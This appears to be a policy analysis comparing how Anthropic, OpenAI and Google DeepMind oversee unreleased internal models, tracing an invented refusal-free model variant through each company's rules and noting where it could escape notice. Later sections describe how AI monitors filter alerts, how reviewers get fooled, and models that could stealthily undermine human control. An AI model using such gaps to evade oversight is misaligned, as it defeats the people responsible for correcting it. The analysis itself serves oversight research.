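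The disagreement depends on how a harmful model is more likely to slip through. A senior insider is the better choice if the main risk is that the overseer never hears of the model, but the worse one if the main risk is that the overseer wants it to go ahead. Commercial pressure makes the second more likely. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

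The one body at Anthropic that could offset this is the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard reported that its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is a founder. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee or give it a part in approving Risk Reports.

### The invented case under Anthropic's rules

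Of the three invented models, Model A is on sale, so a Risk Report must cover it. Model B is the unreleased successor that 300 staff use. A Risk Report must also cover B if staff let it do large-scale research on its own. If they use it only as an assistant, a report must cover it only if Anthropic determines that it is significantly riskier than the models it has already reported on. The RSO would very probably know about B in either case, because so many staff use it.

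Model C, the copy of B without refusals, could be left out of the report. Its main danger is that it could help an attacker with weapons, and that risk does not bring an internal model into scope under version 3.4. Version 3.0 might have covered C if Anthropic had judged that it posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The policy also does not define internal deployment, so the twelve users might say that they are testing C and have not deployed it.

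Two of the twelve have begun to use C for something else. A colleague who disliked this could report it to the RSO, but might wonder which rule the two had broken, since the policy does not require anyone to register a model or get new approval when its use changes. An informal inquiry would be easier, but the policy does not make clear whether someone bound by need-to-know rules may describe a secret project in one.

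The change to the readership matters here too. Under the old rule, all twelve would have received the full Risk Report, assuming they had regular clearance, and any of them could have noticed that C was missing. Suppose Anthropic has 4,000 employees, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, and picks its 200 readers at random. Each of the twelve then has a 5% chance of being among them, and the chance that at least one is comes to about 46%:

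1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Kaplan might know about Model C anyway, because as chief science officer he could have asked for it himself. A successor who didn't work in research would have the same six duties, but would have to rely on someone to mention the model.

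## OpenAI's rules and legal agreements for the Safety and Security Committee

Anthropic gave the job of overseer to a senior insider. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) once had insiders too, but its members are now all outside directors, and agreements with two state governments protect its powers. Management would find it hard to overrule the committee but could more easily leave it uninformed, because its members do not work at the company and learn about its models mostly from management.

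### From advice to authority

In May 2024, OpenAI set up an advisory committee led by Sam Altman and other directors. It also included five senior employees: the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of four safety and security teams. These employees could hardly judge their own work independently, but they would have known about new models because they were building and testing them.

From September 2024, the committee had no employees as members. Its members were Zico Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Some of the company leaders who would now brief the committee had just left it. The committee shared its authority to delay a release with the full board, and OpenAI did not specify which would prevail if they disagreed.

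In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments. OpenAI needed their acceptance because state attorneys general supervise charities, and its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds assets in California. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The clause does not make this power depend on the full board's approval. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among Delaware's conditions.

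Kolter has described the committee's powers more mildly. He said in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the agreements largely confirmed what the committee could already do, such as "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than a requirement, but management is likely to agree to one if the committee also has the power to require a delay.

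The agreements also make the committee's powers harder to take away. Before October 2025, OpenAI could have changed those powers on its own. Now the OpenAI Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Anthropic, by contrast, can change the role of its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) with the approval of its own board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's agreement also lets the attorney general meet senior staff of OpenAI Group every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but it does not provide for regular meetings with the SSC.

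On safety and security issues, the SSC's members and the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. A member who allowed a dangerous model to be released because a delay would cost investors money would break this rule. Proving it would be difficult, since directors seldom record improper reasons for their decisions.

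### Training runs and internal use

The committee oversees training and internal use, but the agreements expressly let it halt only releases. It may also be able to stop a training run or prevent staff from using an unreleased model, depending on how one reads two clauses and on documents that OpenAI has not published.

One clause in the California agreement has the SSC oversee safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development would normally include training, and nothing limits deployment to releases to customers. The same clause promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions relating to safety and security, under a contract between the Foundation and the Group. If starting a dangerous training run is such an action, the SSC could refuse to approve it.

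The Group's lawyers could answer that the other clause allows nothing stronger than halting a release, and that stopping a training run is a stronger step. They could add that the approval right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring. OpenAI had described that practice mostly in terms of releases. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the SSC "performs oversight of major model releases".

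The broader reading fits the words "development and deployment" better, and an attorney general who wanted to protect the public would have little reason to prefer the narrower one. But the contract might define the right either way. The committee's powers also rest on a written consent that the board adopted on 15 September 2024. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, called for the release of that consent in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). In September 2026 the campaign was still asking for it, and for the relevant language of the contract. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, so at least one outsider should know what it covers.

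### How a test result reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. It concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In each area it sets two thresholds. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model with Critical capability could open a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The decision on a covered model goes through five steps:

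1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, including tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen and how well the protections work. The SAG judges whether the protections are good enough and makes a recommendation.
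4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any risk that remains.
5. The SSC can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Nobody below the board can block the chief executive. He or his designate appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Under the framework, management can also decide without the SAG, which does not have "the ability to 'filibuster'". This prevents a panel of employees from stalling the company, but it leaves the SSC as the first body in the chain that management doesn't appoint.

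The SSC is also the furthest from the tests. A tester's serious concern that a model was hiding its abilities might take up a page in the tester's notes, a paragraph in the Capabilities Report and a sentence in the committee's briefing, even if everyone involved is honest. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with the safety teams, and the framework requires the company to document the reports that the SAG receives and the reasons for its decisions, so a committee member who wants the original account can ask for it.

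The *Preparedness Framework* predates the restructuring and gives the board the power to reverse a decision, while the two state agreements let the SSC itself require changes. The agreements should prevail, since they bind OpenAI and the framework is only company policy. In 2024, OpenAI also promised that the SSC would approve a new safety framework for model launches. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, however, changes to the framework follow the ordinary process, in which the SAG recommends and management decides. If the two frameworks are the same, OpenAI has moved the approval from the SSC to the management it oversees.

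### Which models enter the chain

The *Preparedness Framework* applies to any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any AI agent used only by staff that substantially advances the capability frontier. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI must choose a suitable checkpoint to assess. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides unclear cases.

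The framework therefore covers some internal models, but mainly those that are more capable than their predecessors. A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for instance when someone removes its refusals. That might count as a significant change in deployment conditions, which also triggers a review, but only if someone regards the altered model as deployed. The SAG can rule only on the doubtful cases that someone brings to it.

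Under the framework's strictest rule, if a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans to release the model. The rule was first seriously tested in August 2026.

### The rewrite that followed Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, one of its upcoming models. The framework contained no safeguards for that level, because OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level.

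Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training of the latest models. The company kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The post describes a monitoring system that sends the most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The post does not mention the SSC. Its part-time directors could not respond within half an hour, but they could receive a monthly list of the alerts and pauses.

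Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had since classed Astra as Critical and restarted the large run on 28 August, without updating the framework. It called the new protections improvised. That is a fair complaint about the order of events, because companies write rules in advance to avoid inventing them under pressure. But OpenAI did slow down and published many of its new requirements.

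OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a more orderly process with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. This matters for internal models because the older rules let many of them pass into everyday staff use without any review. The SSC's role is less definite. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, which leaves open which decisions either of them will see. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* still appears to be the published one.

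In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. It added that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation". According to Not For Private Gain, the newer document mostly covers models deployed outside the company and is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law. If that is right, the rules that apply to internal models have less legal force.

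### What the committee has a right to see

The California agreement gives Kolter the right to observe "all PBC Board and committee meetings", where the PBC is OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation. He also receives "all information regularly shared with the PBC Board", and any additional information the board receives about the safety and security of AI. The agreement therefore guarantees him everything the Group's directors receive except non-routine information on other subjects.

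Suppose management sends the directors a one-off memo about renting computers for a confidential research project. Somebody has to decide whether the memo is about safety or about money. If it is about money, Kolter has no right to a copy, though he might hear the directors discuss it.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee as a whole can also "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership" as needed for the board's oversight. This goes further than Kolter's right, because the committee can demand information that the Group's directors have never seen. For example, it could ask for a list of every model on the company's machines and the people who can load each one. But management can revise the framework, and management would compile the information the committee requested.

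The strongest right in the California agreement is the Foundation's right to free support from the Group. Under a support contract, the Group must provide the research, AI models, tools and employees that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The Group cannot end the contract without the Foundation's written consent.

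The Foundation could use this contract to borrow an engineer, give her access to the storage records, and have her compare them with management's list of models. This would check whether the list is complete, which the other two rights do not allow. The Foundation could also ask to search the records of Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". Anthropic's published policy gives the RSO nothing comparable.

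Using the contract this way would take some resolve. Most members of the board that decides what the Foundation needs, including Altman, also direct the Group. The Group can insist on arrangements that protect the value of its intellectual property, which might mean long negotiations over who sees a secret project. The borrowed engineer would also eventually return to the managers whose records she had checked.

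### Five part-time directors

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought the committee to five members, if none of the four from 2025 has left. Kolter also runs a university department. OpenAI has not published how many hours the members spend on committee work. If each of the five spent one day a week, the committee would oversee a company of thousands with the equivalent of one full-time employee.

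Staff could make up for this. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the Group, although it had hired people to make grants. The campaign also wants OpenAI to publish how much funding and how many staff the committee has. It quotes court testimony in which Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

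The campaign's members are critics of OpenAI, and the committee may have unannounced help. Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to describe its oversight work. Still, a dozen auditors would cost a tiny fraction of the Foundation's stake in the Group, which was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. OpenAI also set a precedent in 2024, when it promised to retain outside experts to support the committee's work, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

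Christiano adds technical knowledge. In his statement on joining, he wrote that AI could soon begin to automate AI research, leading to a rapid gain in capability and an irreversible loss of human control. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he stressed that this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

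Someone who holds these views is unlikely to approve a dangerous model out of complacency. He is also mainly concerned with what happens inside an AI company before any release, where the committee's powers are least clear. His statement lists no matters from which he would recuse himself.

The appointment probably fulfils another commitment to the states, which required at least one director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Christiano is only an observer on the Group's board. The agreement guarantees observation rights and information only to the committee's chair, so his observer role must rest on some other arrangement, which OpenAI might be able to change without telling either attorney general.

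### Who could replace the members

The Group's shareholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Such a vote can't affect Kolter and Christiano because they are not Group directors. The committee's other members could lose their seats on the Group's board if investors thought them too cautious, but they would remain on the Foundation's board and the committee.

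The Foundation's own board poses a greater danger to the members. The SSC is one of its committees, so the board presumably chooses who sits on it, and most of its directors also sit on the Group's board. California's agreement makes Kolter the chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee him a term. It requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general of changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership. The board could therefore leave the committee's powers in place and appoint people less inclined to use them. California would probably notice if Kolter left suddenly, but it might have no grounds to object.

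The Foundation owns shares in the Group and holds a warrant that entitles it to more if the Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant could bias the SSC's decisions on deployment. The effect on any one decision should be small. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If a pause stopped all growth for a full year, the required rate over the other 14 years would be about 17.9%. Delaying one release by a few weeks would hardly change the Foundation's chances of receiving the extra shares, though abandoning a whole line of powerful models might change them significantly.

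The committee's members are more likely than Jared Kaplan at Anthropic to object to a model, because they must disregard financial considerations on safety questions and can halt a release over the chief executive's objection. But they are less likely to learn about a model if nobody tells them, because unlike Kaplan, they don't work at the company day to day.

### The invented case under OpenAI's rules

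Before the release of Model A, the product, staff would test it, the SAG would make a recommendation, the chief executive would decide, and company leaders would brief the SSC, which could halt the release.

Model B, the stronger successor that 300 staff use, would probably enter the chain too. The *Preparedness Framework* covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and since November 2026 OpenAI has described a safety review before any internal deployment. Kolter would probably hear of B, because the Group's directors would expect news of their next product. If the committee thought B too dangerous for staff to use, it could invoke its approval right. Management might reply that the right covers only releases, and the contract that would settle the question is unpublished.

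Model C may exist because the framework calls for tests on a version of B that almost never refuses, which "may require a separate model variant" such as C. C's results would appear in B's Capabilities Report as a description of B's abilities. The framework does not require staff to delete C after the tests or to report that they have kept it.

When two of the twelve users begin to use C for something else, any of the others could report it under OpenAI's policy for staff complaints. The company promises to track and investigate such reports, but the framework does not require it to pass them to the SSC. The new monitoring might also record what the two are doing, since OpenAI says it covers all internal deployments that use tools, but those records would go to the company's own teams.

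The committee could find C only by asking the right person the right question. If it asked management for a list of deployed models, it might get only A and B, because management regards C as test equipment. But the framework's security rules for highly capable models require the company to log access to them. An engineer on loan to the Foundation could use those logs to list every set of model weights loaded in the past month. If C ran on machines that kept the logs, her list would include C and the names of its twelve users.

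## Google DeepMind's published rules for its safety councils

Google DeepMind describes its Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) as an adviser that makes recommendations about other people's projects. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release even if the chief executive objects. But the RSC may hear about a model very early, sometimes before it is trained.

### Advice at an early stage

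The most detailed account of the RSC dates from October 2023, shortly before the UK AI Safety Summit, when a British minister had asked the company how it managed the risks of its most advanced models. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described the council as a "rotating set" of senior leaders meant to represent different teams and functions. By then the council had been meeting regularly for more than five years. It recommended whether the company should continue developing or deploying a model, and it could recommend safety or ethical conditions.

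The council got much of its information from the Responsible Development and Innovation team. When researchers proposed to develop or update a model, this team worked with them to find out whether it might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team and the developers carried out an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which set out the model's risks, its benefits and the planned safeguards. They revised the assessment at several stages of development, and the council used it along with the model's test results.

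Assessing a proposal lets an overseer ask for changes while they are still cheap, because the assessment can begin before the company has spent any money on training. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's Capabilities Reports, by contrast, describe models that already exist. But the assessment happens only if the researchers tell the responsibility team about the model and the team decides that it might be risky. A researcher who spends a week retraining an existing model may not think of the result as an update that needs assessment.

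The RSC measures projects against Google's AI Principles, which cover much more than severe risks. In 2023 they included avoiding unfair bias and upholding scientific standards, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions a further update in 2025. The RSC also reviews research and outside collaborations, so dangerous models may take up only part of its time.

The company credited the council with helping to prompt SynthID, a tool for watermarking AI-generated content. The company's responsibility page does not give a charter, a full list of members, voting rules or a right of access to records. It also doesn't mention any project that the council advised against, so readers cannot tell from it how often the council rejects projects.

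### Four bodies with overlapping names

Google and Google DeepMind have at least four bodies that deal with the safety of advanced AI, and it is easy to mistake another body's powers for the RSC's.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Senior leaders of Google DeepMind, in rotation (as of 2023) | Reviews research, projects and collaborations, and makes recommendations |
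| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, a co-founder | Analyses extreme risks from future AI and recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Google's report does not specify | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks |

Of the four, only the Launch Review forum has a stated power to approve anything. This Google DeepMind forum covers models, while other reviews at Google cover the applications built on them.

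The AGI Futures Council is the only council whose published description includes directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its topics include technical safety and security, but Google describes its job as giving perspectives and recommendations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does not require seeing a list of existing models.

The AGI Safety Council works closely with the RSC, and the two have shared staff. Google DeepMind's advertisement for an AGI safety manager placed the job in the Responsible Development and Innovation team and listed running the AGI Safety Council among its main duties. If that arrangement continues, both councils could miss a model that this team overlooks.

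### From proposal to launch

A new frontier model appears to go through five steps before release. The first three are from the company's 2023 account and the last two are from documents published in 2026, so the early steps may have changed.

1. Researchers propose the model, and the responsibility team considers whether it might pose risks.
2. If it might, they carry out an Ethics and Safety Assessment and update it as the work goes on.
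3. The RSC recommends whether to continue and on what conditions.
4. Before the first release outside Google, staff test the model against the danger levels in the company's safety framework. If it has reached one, "the appropriate governance function" must find that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. The Launch Review forum approves the release.

The RSC therefore advises before the final decision. Google does not explain in its report whether the forum needs a recommendation from the RSC or can approve a model that the RSC advised against. The "governance function" in the fourth step could be the forum, the RSC or another body.

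As an exception to the fourth step, the company can give a model to a small group of trusted outside testers without the full assessment if the governance function decides the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a danger level.

### How the councils dropped out of the framework

Google DeepMind's safety framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. A model that crosses it might reach the level before the next full assessment, so the company has to draw up a response plan.

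Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required approval of the response plan by appropriate governance bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. This wording named the likely bodies but let the company choose any of the three or a different one. The AGI Safety Council also had to periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework.

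Seven months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) no longer had a separate governance section. Its main advance was a rule on internal use. If a model was capable enough to speed up AI research dangerously, the company had to reduce the risk before "large scale internal deployment" as well as before release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which was still the latest version in July, restored a governance section in April 2026. The section's three sentences describe the company's governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mention legal, compliance and safety reviews with a procedure for escalating problems. The document does not mention the RSC or the AGI Safety Council. It drops version 2.0's requirement that a governance body approve the response plan, and instead has the company assess the model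 and involve experts "as needed". Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" now review the company's annual check on whether it has followed the framework.

A GovAI staff member criticised the new section in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) for not identifying who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, but thought the update was an improvement overall. The update added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger safeguards when a model could cause significant but not severe harm.

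Leaving out the names is practical because committees change, and Google's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 might have made a list out of date within months. The unnamed body could also be more senior than the RSC. But an employee who suspects that a review never took place needs to know which body to ask, and outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers are independent of a project without knowing who they are.

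### Who can stop internal use

Version 3.1 changed the test for internal use from the number of users to what they use the model for. It requires approval for a "high-risk internal deployment", in which Google employees use a model for work that could lead to severe harm. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. This is a better test, since ten people running an autonomous research system could do more damage than a thousand using a model to draft emails.

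Such a deployment may begin only after the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable, so the function can block it by withholding approval. Google DeepMind's rule is clearer on this point than OpenAI's agreement with California, which expressly mentions only the power to halt releases. The rule does not specify who decides whether a use is high-risk.

The rule also covers only some dangerous models. It applies when a model has reached one of three levels:

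- It is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that the company cannot rule out its seriously undermining human control.
- Its use has substantially accelerated AI progress.
- It can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

For models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, the framework requires safeguards on releases but no review of internal use. The company explains that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls already deal with misuse by insiders. Anthropic's policy leaves a similar gap for weapons.

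The company must fully assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment, but it tests earlier versions "as appropriate". Staff might therefore use a powerful new model for months before the assessment shows whether their work needed approval.

Under version 3.1, a model reaches the level for accelerated research only once it "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to do so, and gave doubling the earlier rate as an example, which version 3.1 drops. Suppose staff start using a model for research in January and the company can first measure a clear acceleration in June. The model reaches the level in June, so approval under this rule could not have come until the model had been in use for five months. The alert threshold is supposed to give earlier warning, though, and a model capable of that much research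 might already have reached the level for stealth and awareness.

The framework provides even less basis for stopping a training run. The company needs adequate security against theft and tampering to continue developing a model that has reached a danger level, but it does not have to show that the model would be safe to deploy. Version 2.0 also stated that a response plan might put further development on hold if the available safeguards were insufficient. Version 3.1 no longer mentions this option, though Google DeepMind can still pause a training run.

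### Independence from Google

DeepMind originally hoped for stronger outside oversight. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders reportedly got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never published the board's membership. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health work, who published annual reports. The panel ended after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the health team. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, after years of talks, DeepMind had failed to get a legal structure giving it more autonomy from Google.

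Since then the laboratory has moved closer to the centre of Google's business. In April 2023 Google combined it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Fortune (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected the merger to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, is responsible for Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*. If a council of his senior colleagues advised against a new Gemini model, it would be opposing one of his own projects.

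Both known chairs of the RSC, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, are managers. King was a senior director in April 2025 and a vice president by March 2026. An overseer whose career depends on management has a reason to avoid unpopular advice, though there is no sign that King's promotion had anything to do with her decisions on the council.

The other members can become lenient with one another without intending to. A research leader who asks for a delay to a colleague's model in March may bring her own model to the council in June, when that colleague could be judging it. Rotation makes lasting alliances harder to form, but it also brings in new members who may not know what conditions the council recommended a year earlier or whether the developers met them.

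Like Kaplan at Anthropic, the council's members can hear of projects early through their ordinary work, and a council drawn from many teams has more sources than a single officer. If a secret project needs specialists or computers from several departments, a leader from one of them may well sit on the council. This helps less when the only member who knows about the project is the leader responsible for it.

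Google's *Building for our AI future*, published in April 2024, announced that the company was moving its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The transfer of responsibility staff to global affairs, reported in August 2026, moves staff in the opposite direction, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists loss of access among the fears about it.

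Distance from the developers can make a reviewer more independent, and Google could defend the move on that ground. But global affairs is part of management, and its lobbying and policy work gives it an interest in how safe the company's models appear. The staff would be further from the models without gaining a reporting line to the board. If they include the people who prepare the Ethics and Safety Assessments, the RSC's main source of information is now in another part of Google.

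### The invented case under Google DeepMind's rules

Model A, the product, would go through the safety framework's tests and then to the Launch Review forum. The RSC might have advised on it long before.

The RSC would probably know about Model B, the unreleased successor. If the process described in 2023 still operates, the RSC could have begun assessing B when researchers proposed the model, which would be earlier than any published rule guarantees at Anthropic or OpenAI. Under version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind would have had to decide whether 300 users made B's internal deployment "large scale". Under version 3.1, the number is irrelevant. If B has reached one of the three levels and staff use it to automate AI research, the unnamed governance function must approve that use. If they use B only for help with ordinary programming, that use may need no approval.

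Under the framework's glossary, Model C, the copy of B that does not refuse requests, counts as the same model as B because their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. The company promises further tests on new versions, but it decides whether a version needs a full assessment by looking for gains in capability, and removing refusals may not add any. In addition, C's main danger is misuse, for which the framework does not require a review of internal use.

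Two of the twelve users have begun to use C for something else. The framework relies on background checks and access restrictions to prevent misuse by insiders, but these two have presumably passed the checks and have permission to use the model. It also recommends additional security for models at the misuse levels, which may include a team that looks for insider threats and might notice them. If they were using C to automate AI research, their work could count as a high-risk internal deployment, but somebody would have to recognise and report it.

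In 2023 the company was exploring a system of risk categories. For models in the higher categories, it might have tracked every deployment "of the model and its derivatives" and required an internal review before anyone modified the model further. These requirements could have revealed C, which is a derivative of B, because its creators would have needed a review to make it and there would have been a record of its use. Version 3.1 contains neither requirement.

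The RSC might still find C by asking for a list of every version of B and its users. Google's access controls should produce much of the data for that list. But neither the framework nor the company's responsibility page gives the council a right to that data, or states whether the other ten users may describe the project to a council member who is not cleared for it.

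## What the companies report about the models and evidence their overseers receive

Outsiders can't tell from a council's published rules how many of the test results it reads. They need evidence of what it does in practice, and most of that evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a good place to start because they cover models that the company runs only internally.

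### One row for all the internal models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under version 3 of its policy. Anthropic wrote that it had considered all its models, including internal ones. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model and the one its staff used most.

Two appendices cover Anthropic's models. The first lists 19 Claude models in order of release, so it leaves out unreleased models. The second is an inventory of the models Anthropic serves "externally and internally", but it "does not list each model individually". One of its eight rows covers all the internal models, which Anthropic describes as being for research and for narrow jobs such as producing training data. None was more capable than Opus 4.6, and none was as closely connected to the company's tools and systems.

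Anthropic explained that some categories contain many models that it considers low-risk because they are weak or little used. Describing models by category is sensible in a public document, but an overseer who came across an unfamiliar internal model could not use this appendix to check whether Anthropic had counted it. The company may keep a fuller list, since somebody had to sort the models into categories. A stored model that nobody is running might not count as one that Anthropic "serves", so it might not appear at all.

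The row on internal models refers readers to an earlier discussion of the most relevant one. The report has a section on the alignment of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, so that is probably the model it means. This variant closely resembles Model C, the invented copy that does not refuse requests, and Anthropic chose to disclose it publicly. If the company followed its own procedure, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approved the report and so knew about the variant by February 2026. The report's publication does not show how much earlier the officer knew.

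An overseer may know that a model exists without knowing how people use it. Anthropic reported that it did not monitor usage of Claude Gov, a family of models for American national security work. It had assessed the alignment of the version based on Sonnet 4.5 and marked the others "unknown". It listed alignment as "Not evaluated" for models that it or its customers had fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further for a particular purpose.

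### From 10,000 alerts to one sentence

The RSO approves a report that others draft from a much larger body of evidence. Anthropic described how this worked for one safeguard, the monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool that its staff use.

An AI supervisor running on Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A filter running on a smaller model removed common kinds of false alarm, and another tool summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or about one transcript for every 500 alerts raised.

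In Anthropic's tests with staged attacks, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 attacks in the largest test, and 98% and 100% in two smaller ones. Anthropic did not run the same tests on the filter, which could discard a real alert before a person saw it. The report concluded that neither the supervisor nor employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it considered. An RSO who read only that conclusion could not tell whether the filter had discarded an important alert.

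Anthropic reported other weaknesses. Most users let Claude Code make changes without approving each one. Those who reviewed its commands were easy to fool, because almost every command was harmless and they had stopped paying close attention. Staff also occasionally ran small prototypes without further supervision, though usually with limited tools.

The supervisor looks for bad behaviour by models running in Claude Code. It would detect Model C only if one of the twelve users ran it there and it did something suspicious.

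Two of Anthropic's security controls would do more to help find unlisted models. One requires a second employee to approve any request for access to model weights, which should leave a record of who wanted which model. The other prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, which limits where an unlisted model could be. However, the second employee might work on the same secret project as the person making the request. Anthropic also does not claim that its protections would stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. The twelve users of Model C might well fit that definition.

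In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report's conclusion about automated research was inadequately supported because it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic published a report on 14 August 2026 covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In it, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2.

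thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarised what Anthropic had written about them. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, two of the company's strongest models, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intended to use it only internally. Staff were already using it "heavily" for coding and other work, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

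Model 2's lead depended on the measure. It led by 1.5 points on a general capability index, which thezvi equated to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Thezvi suspected that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal tasks and had not given it a full range of general skills.

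The choice of measure matters for any rule that brings internal models to an overseer's attention only when they are much more capable than earlier ones. Model 2 might have looked like a small step on the general index, but the research test clearly showed that it was Anthropic's best model for automating the company's own work, the use that worries Anthropic most.

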